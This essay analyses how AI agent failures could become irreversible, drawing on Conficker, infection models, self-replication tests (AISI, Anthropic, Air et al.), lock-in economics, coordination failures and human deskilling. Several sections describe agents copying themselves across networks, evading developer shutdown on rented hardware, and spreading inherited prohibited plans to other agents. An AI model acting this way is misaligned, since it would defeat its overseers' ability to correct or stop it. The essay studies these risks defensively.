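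In 2020, the developers of Tornado Cash gave up their power to change or shut down the smart contracts that run it. Tornado Cash mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace who sent what to whom. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. Its website went offline and Americans could no longer use it legally, but the contracts kept running, even after a Dutch court convicted one of the developers in 2024. That November, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't block the unchangeable contracts as property, because nobody owns them or can keep other people from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

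The sanctions still greatly reduced the use of Tornado Cash, since most people access smart contracts through websites and exchanges that obey the law. So a government can cut off many of a program's users even if it can't shut the program down.

Users can also overrule a contract if enough of them agree. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, and took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million. The contract's rules prevented the attacker from spending the money for several weeks. In July, most of the network switched to a new version of the software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept running the old version as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

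In the next large loss, in November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed shared code that many digital wallets depended on, which froze more than 500,000 ether. A similar rescue was technically possible, but Ethereum's users could not agree on it, and the money is still frozen. The contracts' rules made both losses permanent, so recovery depended on whether the users would act together.

An AI agent could keep its money and some of its rules in a contract like this, but not its model. Every computer that checks the blockchain repeats each calculation, so running a large language model there would be far too expensive. The model has to run on hardware that belongs to someone. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed people who build agents that hold their own cryptocurrency and run on tamper-resistant hardware. The builders mostly want users to trust that the developer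 won't take the funds. The same design stops the developer from correcting the agent, although the hardware's owner can still unplug the machine.

Rented hardware raises a similar problem. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, describes an agent that arranges to run on an outside cloud service, beyond the control of the company that made it. He says in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that nobody would turn it off, because either it pays its bills or the customer who pays them doesn't know it is there. The agent's developer would depend on the cloud company to shut it down. The cloud company could do so, as it would with any fraudulent account, but it would need a reason to look.

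### A worm that outlasted its makers

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, copied itself between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. Within months it was on millions of machines whose owners hadn't installed the fix. Infected machines checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions. Security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a working group to register or block those addresses before the worm's makers could use them.

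The working group largely took control of the worm away from its makers, who eventually abandoned it, but cleaning the infected machines went much worse. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. National centers set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference, and the worm was disappearing more slowly than people were replacing old Windows computers.

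By then, nobody was protecting Conficker from removal. It lasted because the owners of infected machines didn't know or didn't care, and the worm did them little harm. Defenders could see the infected machines but generally had no right to change them. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a different piece of malware from more than 4,000 American computers under court orders. That is a useful precedent, but Conficker infected millions of machines, and a court's authority ends at the border.

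### Spread against removal

Let i be the share of vulnerable machines that are infected, b the rate at which an infected machine infects others, and g the rate at which people clean machines. Then

di/dt = b·i(1 − i) − g·i.

The first term is new infections, which slow down as clean machines run out, and the second is removal. A cleaned machine can catch the infection again. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives two resting points, i = 0 and i = 1 − g/b. If b is 0.4 per day and g is 0.1 per day, the infection settles at 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 75% of machines.

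Doubling the removal rate to 0.2 lowers this only to 50%, and a rate of 0.3 lowers it to 25%. The infection dies out only when the removal rate reaches 0.4, the rate of spread. Defenders may therefore see only modest gains from a large effort until they are close to that threshold.

They also have to sustain the higher removal rate. Suppose they raise removal to 0.5 when 75% of machines are infected. After 30 days, only about 1% are infected, but if they then relax to 0.1, the infection is back at 70% in just over three weeks. Getting it below one machine in a million takes about four months at the higher rate. Even then, if removal drops back to 0.1, a single surviving copy has a 75% chance of restarting the outbreak, because it is four times as likely to spread as to be removed.

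The long-run level of infection depends only on b and g, and the absorbing state is the one with no infection, so this is not hysteresis. The infection is hard to reverse because defenders have to either remove every copy or keep removal high forever.

Defenders can also stop the infection by fixing the flaw that lets it in. If a share v of machines can't be infected, the infection dies out once v is above 1 − g/b. With the original numbers, defenders could protect just over three quarters of machines and leave removal at 0.1. Cleaning a machine without fixing the flaw leaves it open to reinfection. In 2025, US authorities took down a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under a criminal's control, and up to 95,000 machines became available to other criminals. *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that a rival group soon captured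 more than a quarter of them.

Among other simplifications, the model treats every machine as equally easy to reach and clean, and it assumes that defenders don't learn. Real defenders work harder as the damage grows, so g would probably rise during a serious outbreak.

### When agents pass on a plan

Agents could also spread a failure without copying any software. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) propose in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that harmful behavior can spread through a group of agents like a disease. One agent finds a forbidden shortcut during ordinary work. Other agents read about it in messages or shared files, adopt it and pass it on. Some later correct themselves, or an operator resets them. This process changes only the text each agent is working from, not the models' weights, which are the numbers set by training.

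Whether the behavior spreads depends on R₀, the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. R₀ equals d × q, where d is how many agents receive the plan before the affected agent recovers or is reset, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts it. It plays the same role as b/g, which was 4 in the machine model. If an affected agent reaches eight others and a quarter adopt the plan, R₀ is 2 and the behavior can spread widely. If operators cut the time before a reset by more than half, R₀ drops below 1 and every outbreak ends. When R₀ is 0.8, one deviation leads to an average of five affected agents, including the first.

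Making deviations rarer lowers the chance that an outbreak starts, but it doesn't lower R₀, so an outbreak that does start spreads just as far. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of starting an outbreak, a million independent decisions give a 63% chance of at least one. Making deviations ten times rarer cuts that to about 10%.

Wu and colleagues gave agents a half-finished task in which an earlier agent had already planned a prohibited action, then told them to continue. The agents almost never did anything prohibited on normal tasks, but they often carried out the inherited plan. They did so more often than when asked directly for the same thing. The researchers also found that some test setups let supposedly separate agents exchange data.

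As the paper acknowledges, its results don't establish how often agents deviate naturally or demonstrate an outbreak that spreads by itself. A modified model wrote the harmful plans, each test covered a single handoff, and each model attempted each of the 20 scenarios once per condition. Some agents that did no harm had timed out, so the test doesn't measure recovery either. The results do suggest that developers who test agents only on fresh tasks will miss the problem.

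As with the wrong majorities, if one company runs all the affected agents, it can reset them together. The agents would be much harder to stop if they could also move to other people's machines.

### Can agents copy themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked models' ability to copy themselves since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, shows that the success rate on simplified self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% in two years. AISI had not seen any model try to copy itself without prompting.

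One of AISI's test suites, RepliBench, divides replication into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of where they are stored, getting the copy running on other computers, and keeping it there. In an early round, AISI found that five leading models could do many of the individual steps but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. A model that passes every step separately may still be unable to do them in sequence, but failing one is good evidence that it can't. AISI still thought in its trends report that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in the real world, partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to computing power, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

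Newer models have done the whole sequence in tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that broke into a network of deliberately vulnerable machines and set up working copies of a model there. A copy could then do the same to another machine. Success rates ranged from a small minority of attempts to most, depending on the model. An outside observer quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". That is fair, but even Conficker, a worm with no planner, was hard to remove.

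In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published tests of models small enough to run on cheap household devices. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that its researchers got 15 Android TV boxes to run a fairly large model together, though slowly. Models with up to 30 billion parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights, could do many of the replication steps but could not reliably complete the full sequence. A larger open model, GLM-5.2, completed it in a simplified network with some security measures removed. Anthropic projected that small models could also complete it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Its experiments did not show replication through commercial data centers, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

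In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post interesting but suspected "vendor exaggeration", since Anthropic sells AI and benefits from seeming to be at the frontier. Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treated the scenario as hypothetical and said nobody yet knows how likely it is. Her position seems the most reasonable. The tests show that the steps are possible, but the forecast extends a trend to devices and networks that Anthropic made easier than real ones.

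### The persistent botnet

Anthropic's post added detail to a claim that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made in September. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He based much of his argument on the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test with their safety filters off.

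Security experts mostly objected to the words "entire internet". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet runs on millions of routers from different makers with different operating systems, so there is no single system to compromise. This is a strong argument against a total takeover, but it doesn't rule out a disaster. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached only a small share of the world's computers and still grounded flights. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, expects that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect (quoted in Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*).

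The word "persistent" matters more for irreversibility, and the main objection to it is that an AI botnet needs computing power to run its model. An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that a company selling access to a model can watch for misuse and cut it off, and that attackers who use an open model have to pay for the computing. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The chips that run the largest models are also scarce, and most are in data centers whose owners track their use.

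The leash is weaker for a model that runs on hijacked devices, because neither a model provider nor a cloud company sees it. But such a model would be slow and conspicuous in other ways:

- Size. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes even after compression to half a byte per parameter, while Conficker took up less than a megabyte. Sending 15 gigabytes over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second takes about 100 minutes, and a TV box rarely has a reason to upload that much.
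- Fragility. If 15 devices have to work together to run one copy, and owners clean or unplug each one at a rate of 10% a day, the whole group lasts a day only about one time in five. It would have to keep finding replacements.
- Speed. Anthropic said that parts of the replication process could take days on weak hardware. If each infected machine infects only one more every ten days, removing more than 10% of them a day is enough to clear the infection.

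Slow spread helps only if removal is faster, and removal from household devices can be very slow. If Conficker fell from about 6 million machines to 1 million over six years, the net decline was around 30% a year, or 0.08% a day. At that removal rate, a worm that spreads from each infected device to one new device every ten days would end up on about 99% of vulnerable devices. Conficker's figure is probably too pessimistic, since owners had little reason to remove a worm that had stopped doing anything, and reinfections hid some of the removals. People would work harder to remove something that was emptying bank accounts. Still, many household devices get no security updates, and their owners may not know how to reset them.

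A persistent AI botnet on cheap devices seems more plausible and less harmful than a takeover of the internet. Conficker persisted for years without stopping the internet from working. A botnet becomes an irreversible failure only if it keeps doing damage that people can neither block nor work around. Anthropic's researchers advise making devices harder to infect and preparing for a world where replicators "are here to stay". Spam is an encouraging precedent. Nobody has eliminated the botnets that send it, but filters keep most of it out of inboxes.

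### Switching off everything else

If defenders couldn't find or clean the infected machines, they could in theory attack the systems that the agents depend on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, examines three measures against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. It considers only measures that someone could in principle take quickly and alone. The three are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere damages electronics over a huge area; a global internet shutdown; and a specialised "tool AI" sent to fight the rogue one. None is a reliable solution, and all risk severe collateral damage, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

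An electromagnetic pulse might destroy large power transformers, turning a software failure into a physical one. Misra's point that a network with no central switch is hard for an AI to seize also applies to governments trying to shut it down globally. A shutdown would also cut off the engineers who had to clean the machines. A tool AI would have to enter other people's computers, as the FBI did, but in every country at once, and it would need a dependable off switch of its own.

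If only a pulse or a shutdown could remove an AI, the failure would probably count as irreversible because either remedy would do so much harm, unless the AI was doing even more. Smaller measures, such as disconnecting one type of device or blocking one kind of traffic, would do much less harm, but it takes time to find out what to block. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack, and identifying who was behind it emerged as a key need. They learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents only in the second turn, about a week later in the game. In the model above, an infection that starts small grows about eightfold in a week.

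## Why might everyone stay with an arrangement that has failed?

Conficker lasted because nobody could clean every infected machine. Some bad arrangements last even though every user is free to leave, because leaving benefits a user only if enough others leave too.

Suppose 100 users share standard A, a format in which their agents exchange messages. Standard A is worth 10 to each user, plus 0.1 for every person who uses it, including themselves. With everyone on A, each gets 20. Standard B is worth 12 plus 0.1 per person, so if everyone moved to B, each would get 22. But someone who moves alone gets only 12.1, so nobody moves.

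| People on B | Worth of A to each of its users | Worth of B to each of its users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 12.1 |
| 20 | 18 | 14 |
| 40 | 16 | 16 |
| 60 | 14 | 18 |
| 80 | 12 | 20 |
| 100 | nobody left | 22 |

The tipping point is 40 people on B. With fewer, the people on B do better to go back to A, and with more, the people on A do better to switch to B. So about 40 people have to move together before B is the better choice. Even then, all 100 users get 16 each instead of the 20 they had before. The movers don't get back to 20 until 80 people are on B, so a switch that is worth making can look like a mistake halfway through.

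Now suppose A fails because someone finds a way to hijack agents through it, and its basic value falls from 10 to 4. Each user still gets 14, more than the 12.1 from leaving alone, so everyone stays, even though each would get 22 if they all left together. But the failure has lowered the tipping point from 40 people to 10. If A's basic value fell below about 2, users would leave without any coordination. Lock-in is therefore harder to escape when an arrangement is mediocre than when it is a disaster.

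A converter that lets B users reach people on A can remove the problem. Even with the original A, a person who switches alone gains if the converter preserves at least 80% of the value of contact with everyone else.

### How a poor standard can win

A product has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Economists call this a network effect when it happens because users can reach or work with one another. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance can decide which of two technologies with increasing returns takes over, and that the winner may not be the better one.

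In a simple version of his model, customers arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer technology A and half prefer technology B, and getting the preferred one is worth 1. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first the lead moves back and forth at random. But once A is 11 buyers ahead, its lead is worth 1.1, so even people who prefer B buy A, and B never sells again. On average, one technology gets that far ahead after 121 customers.

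Lock-in is an absorbing state, and reversing it gets more expensive over time. Just after A locks in, a subsidy slightly above 0.1 would persuade someone who prefers B to buy it. After another 100 customers, the subsidy would have to be more than 10. This fits Arthur's conclusion that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo lock-in.

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Other makers soon sold typewriters whose mechanism didn't jam, some with a layout David considers more sensible. QWERTY became the standard in the 1890s anyway.

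David's explanation is that typists had begun to learn touch typing on QWERTY. A typewriter was more useful if employers could find people trained on it, and typists gained more from learning the layout that most offices had. Retraining a typist cost much more than changing the keys on a new machine, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, accept that QWERTY won but deny that it was the wrong choice. They found "virtually no evidence" that it is worse than its main rival, the Dvorak keyboard. David had relied on a wartime US Navy experiment in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a magazine version of the case against the QWERTY story, describes flaws in that experiment. The Navy's method cut the QWERTY group's measured gains by almost half. According to a professor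 who later ran his own keyboard test, the person in charge was August Dvorak, who owned the patent.

Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right about keyboards. Anyone can now switch a computer to Dvorak in its settings without coordinating with others, but hardly anyone does, which suggests that the gain is small compared with the effort of relearning. Some laboratory evidence also supports them. The blog post Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 study by the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case of lock-in to an inferior product in their experiments and concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists".

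Another reason for optimism is that somebody may profit from moving users off a much worse arrangement. In the example with 100 users, a company that owned B could pay each of the first 40 people the difference between A and B at the moment they moved. This would cost 160 in total, while the completed switch would be worth an extra 200 to users in every later period. But this requires an owner who can collect that gain, and nobody owns an open protocol in a way that would let them do so.

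AI agents would also be much cheaper to retrain than typists, because an operator can teach an agent a new format by changing its instructions. But an agent that has learned B still can't use it with agents that only know A, so the network effect remains.

### Conventions that agents settle on by themselves

Agents can also get locked in to a convention nobody designed. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last few rounds, and the prompt didn't mention a wider group, whereas De Marzo and colleagues' agents could see everyone's opinions. Groups of 24 still converged on one letter out of ten, by about the fifteenth round for three of the four models, and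 groups of up to 200 also converged.

The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one of two letters and had some agents always use the other. They counted how many such agents it took to convert the whole group:

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the letter the group favors | Needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
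| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The favored letter is the one that groups usually settle on when they start with no history. Individual agents with no history showed no preference between the two letters, so testing one agent wouldn't reveal which convention will be hard to overturn. The 2% figure represents a single agent, tested over three runs, so it is less firm than it looks.

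Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have read about this well-known game during training and be reproducing its usual result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that groups don't always settle on the same convention, which is hard to explain by memory alone. The objection would matter a lot for claims that agents invent social norms, but it matters less for lock-in, because a convention is just as hard to leave if the agents learned from a textbook to stick to it.

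Overturning a convention and restoring it can take very different numbers of agents. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated thresholds for large groups choosing among emotion words. In groups running on a version of DeepSeek, 3% of agents, if committed, could move everyone from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63%. For another pair of words, the group switched without any push, and no number of committed agents could switch it back. A small minority can be enough because it moves the group towards a word it already favors. In De Marzo and colleagues' opinion experiments, the stubborn agents had to push the group away from its leaning, so reversing the change was easier than making it.

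Flint and colleagues also found that a group unable to move directly from one word to a second may get there through a third. Fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate stop took fewer committed agents in total than the direct move. Indirect routes are useful to an attacker, but someone trying to repair the arrangement could use them too.

In most real systems, agents don't deal with everyone equally. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents on networks in which a few hubs have many connections. The agents followed response patterns recorded earlier from real models. On the most unequal network, the median share of agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they were the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they were the least connected. Correcting the 300 best-connected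 agents would therefore be a much better way to repair a convention than correcting 1,600 chosen at random, assuming that their operators agree.

As in the opinion experiments, a restarted group tends to return to the convention it favors, so a restart repairs the damage only if that convention is good. If it isn't, someone has to give the agents an explicit rule.

### When people stop seeing the failure

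In the example of standards A and B, users know that B is better. But users might also stay because they have come to believe that A works well. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how AI could cause this. In the model, an AI system and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person gathers evidence, tells the AI what they think, and takes its answer into account. The AI bases its answer on what people have told it. Each side treats the other as an independent source, so when the AI's answer reflects a person's own view, that person counts it as new evidence.

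Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Confidence that starts with the AI reaches N − 1 people, each of whom adopts a share λ₂ of it, and the AI then takes back a share λ₁ from each of them. One round trip therefore multiplies it by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate. The random errors in the earliest evidence then outweigh everything people learn later, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually does. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so trust only slightly above that modest level seems to be enough for lock-in.

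This depends heavily on the AI adding up people's confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the product would be λ₂ regardless of group size. People would then get locked in only if they gave the AI's stated confidence more than full weight. Real systems probably fall between adding and averaging. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

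They also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", which ran on the same model and got its views from the group. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, the group ended up near one extreme. But the simulated people received no new evidence from outside, so nothing could have corrected them.

The real-world evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downward each time a new version of a model replaced an old one. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. A test on the most active 1% of users suggested a loss of variety on all six measures,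 but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and a loss of variety does not show that a false belief has become impossible to dislodge.

### Repairs that need many companies

Even if everyone agrees that something has failed and knows the remedy, the companies may not carry it out. Suppose five companies' agents share a flaw, and each company can fix its own agents at a cost of 3. Each fix is worth 1 to each of the five companies. A company that acts alone pays 3 and gets 1. If all five act, each pays 3 and gets 5, a gain of 2. But if the other four act and the fifth doesn't, the fifth gets 4 and pays nothing.

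This is harder than changing a standard. Once everyone has moved to B, nobody wants to go back, so the users only need to agree on a date. The five companies would be tempted to drop their fixes after the date had passed, so somebody would have to check on them and penalise those who did. Past repairs went well or badly largely according to whether a company that acted alone gained by it, and who could make the others follow:

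| Repair | What a party gained by acting alone | Who could make others follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New internet protocol, 1983 | Little, since it needed others to talk to | The US Defense Department, which ran the network | Nearly complete within months |
| Year 2000 bug | Most of the benefit | Nobody, but the date was fixed | Few serious failures |
| DNS Flag Day, 2019 | Less than nothing | A few software makers and large operators, acting together | Little disruption |
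| IPv6, since 1995 | Little | Nobody worldwide | Nearly half of Google's users by 2025 |
| Log4j, since 2021 | Most of the benefit, if it knew it had the flaw | Each government, for its own agencies | About 13% of downloads still vulnerable in 2024 |

In 1983 the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, switched to the protocols that the internet still uses. It had only about 400 computers. Its managers announced the date more than a year ahead, and in 1982 they briefly blocked the old protocol to show stragglers what was coming. Any site that refused to switch would have lost its connection.

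In the Year 2000 case, programs that stored years as two digits would have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, mostly to their own systems and for their own benefit. Some countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, so people still argue about how much of the spending was necessary.

DNS Flag Day shows that companies can coordinate without a government. Some of the servers behind the internet's address directory didn't respond properly to a newer kind of query, so the programs that looked up addresses waited and then sent the query again in the old form, which slowed everyone down. If one company had dropped this workaround alone, some websites would have stopped working only for its users, who would have blamed the company. The makers of the main lookup programs and operators such as Google and Cloudflare agreed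 to drop it from 1 February 2019. Owners of the faulty servers then had to fix them, or their websites would be unreachable for many internet users.

IPv6 is a newer version of the internet's addressing system, designed because the old one was running out of addresses. The two versions can't communicate directly, so a network that adopts IPv6 has to run both for years and gains little until others follow. Networks also found that many customers could share one old address, which made switching less urgent. Adoption has been fastest where networks had a particular reason to switch. France made IPv6 support a condition of its 5G licenses, and Jio, a new Indian mobile operator, built its network around IPv6 from the beginning.

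Log4j is a free piece of code that thousands of programs use to keep records. A flaw in it let attackers take over a machine by getting it to record a particular message. A fix was available within days of the flaw's announcement in December 2021. Companies didn't need to act together to apply it, but many didn't know that a program they had bought contained Log4j, and they had to wait for the seller to update it. Sonatype, which runs the main public library of Java code, reported in 2024 that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions. So even without lock-in, a repair can stall if people don't know where the faulty part is.

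An agent failure could have several of these problems at once. A flaw in a shared agent protocol might need simultaneous changes, as the faulty directory servers did, and also go unnoticed inside products, as Log4j did. Agents could help with the second problem by searching a company's software for the faulty part.

### Who could order a halt?

When agents from many developers are causing damage, an agreed date may come too late. Someone would need the authority to stop them all, and nobody currently has it.

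The organisations that maintain the shared protocols can publish a safer version, but they can't make anyone install it. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 and handed in December 2025 to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open software projects. The Linux Foundation also hosts Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents. Neither protocol has a switch that stops the agents that use it. The largest companies could agree to refuse connections that use an unsafe version, much as DNS operators did on DNS Flag Day. This would probably work, but organising DNS Flag Day took months.

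The European Union has the clearest legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can also require companies to withdraw a dangerous AI system within at most 15 working days.

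These powers suit a single unsafe product better than an emergent failure. The Commission would have to deal with each developer separately, and every model might comply with the rules when tested alone. Three weeks is also a long time in a fast-moving failure. A recall works well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can stop serving it, but it doesn't stop copies that people have already downloaded. The powers also cover only the European market, although a developer might find it simpler to withdraw a model everywhere.

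The two countries with the most advanced AI industries have only a way to talk to each other. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be valuable if each government would otherwise mistake runaway agents for an attack by the other. But it can lead to a halt only if each government can stop the agents on its own side.

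A halt would depend on model developers and cloud companies each deciding to cut off their own customers. If five developers ran the models behind 90% of the affected agents, their decisions alone might stop most of the damage. But the first to act would anger its customers while its competitors kept theirs, which is the problem that the lookup companies faced before DNS Flag Day. Companies that agreed to halt together might also worry about breaking antitrust law. Congress dealt with a similar worry in 1998 by giving companies a temporary antitrust exemption to cooperate on the Year 2000 bug. A standing exemption for agent emergencies, limited to short halts that the companies report to a regulator, would let them agree in advance on who calls whom and what each of them will switch off.

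## Could people take over again if the agents stopped working?

A halt would stop the damage, but people would then have to do the agents' work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why taking over from automation is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, usually the hardest, to people. The operator then mainly watches the machine and steps in when it fails. Conditions are unusual during a failure, and the operator may not have run the plant by hand for months.

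Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually, a chance their successors won't have had. Likewise, a company that hands its accounts to agents can rely for some years on staff who used to do the accounts themselves. The fallback gets weaker during those years, though it still looks sound.

### Doctors, pilots and programmers

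The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using software to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

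Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that this was a before-and-after comparison in one country, so a change in patients or season could explain the result. The computer scientist Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points to workload, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived and busier doctors may have missed more. The drop was also larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, according to The Hospitalist. That could mean that good doctors had more skill to lose, or that those centres had an unusually good first three months. Romańczyk found the result surprising and suspects that overreliance on AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025).

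Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens once the software has gone. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
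|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when their unassisted results fell. The Norwegian design is closer to a sudden loss of agents, so its result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a real decline in skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a drop from 28% to about 23%, and they had used the software for only months. The doctors in both countries also still did every examination themselves, whereas agents that do a whole task leave people much less practice.

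Pilots seem to keep some skills better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing failed instruments. But Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found that pilots who got less practice were worse at flying by hand. Someone taking over from an agent would first need to work out where things stand, which is close to what Casner's pilots had trouble with.

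Programmers who learn with AI may never gain the skills they would need to take over from agents. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect among students with unrestricted access to GPT-4, who scored 17% lower on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints but withheld the answers caused no such loss, which suggests that the effect depends on how people use AI.

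### When the experts leave

Even if nobody forgets anything, skilled people retire and change jobs. If 8% of a skilled workforce leaves each year and nobody trains replacements, about 51% remains after eight years (0.92⁸). If the people who stay also lose 5% of their skill each year for lack of practice, half of the total skill is gone in about five years.

If the agents then fail and each remaining expert can train one newcomer every four years, the workforce gains 25% a year and loses 8%, a net growth of 17%. It returns to its original size in about 4 years after 8 years of neglect, and in about 13 years after 24. This recovery is slow, but it works as long as some experts are left to teach. If none are left, people have to rediscover the skill.

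In December 2015, attackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies, opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and disabled equipment that control rooms used to operate substations. The companies still had their experts, and crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The companies then ran parts of their networks manually for months. Analysts noted at the time that some more automated American utilities had no manual controls to fall back on.

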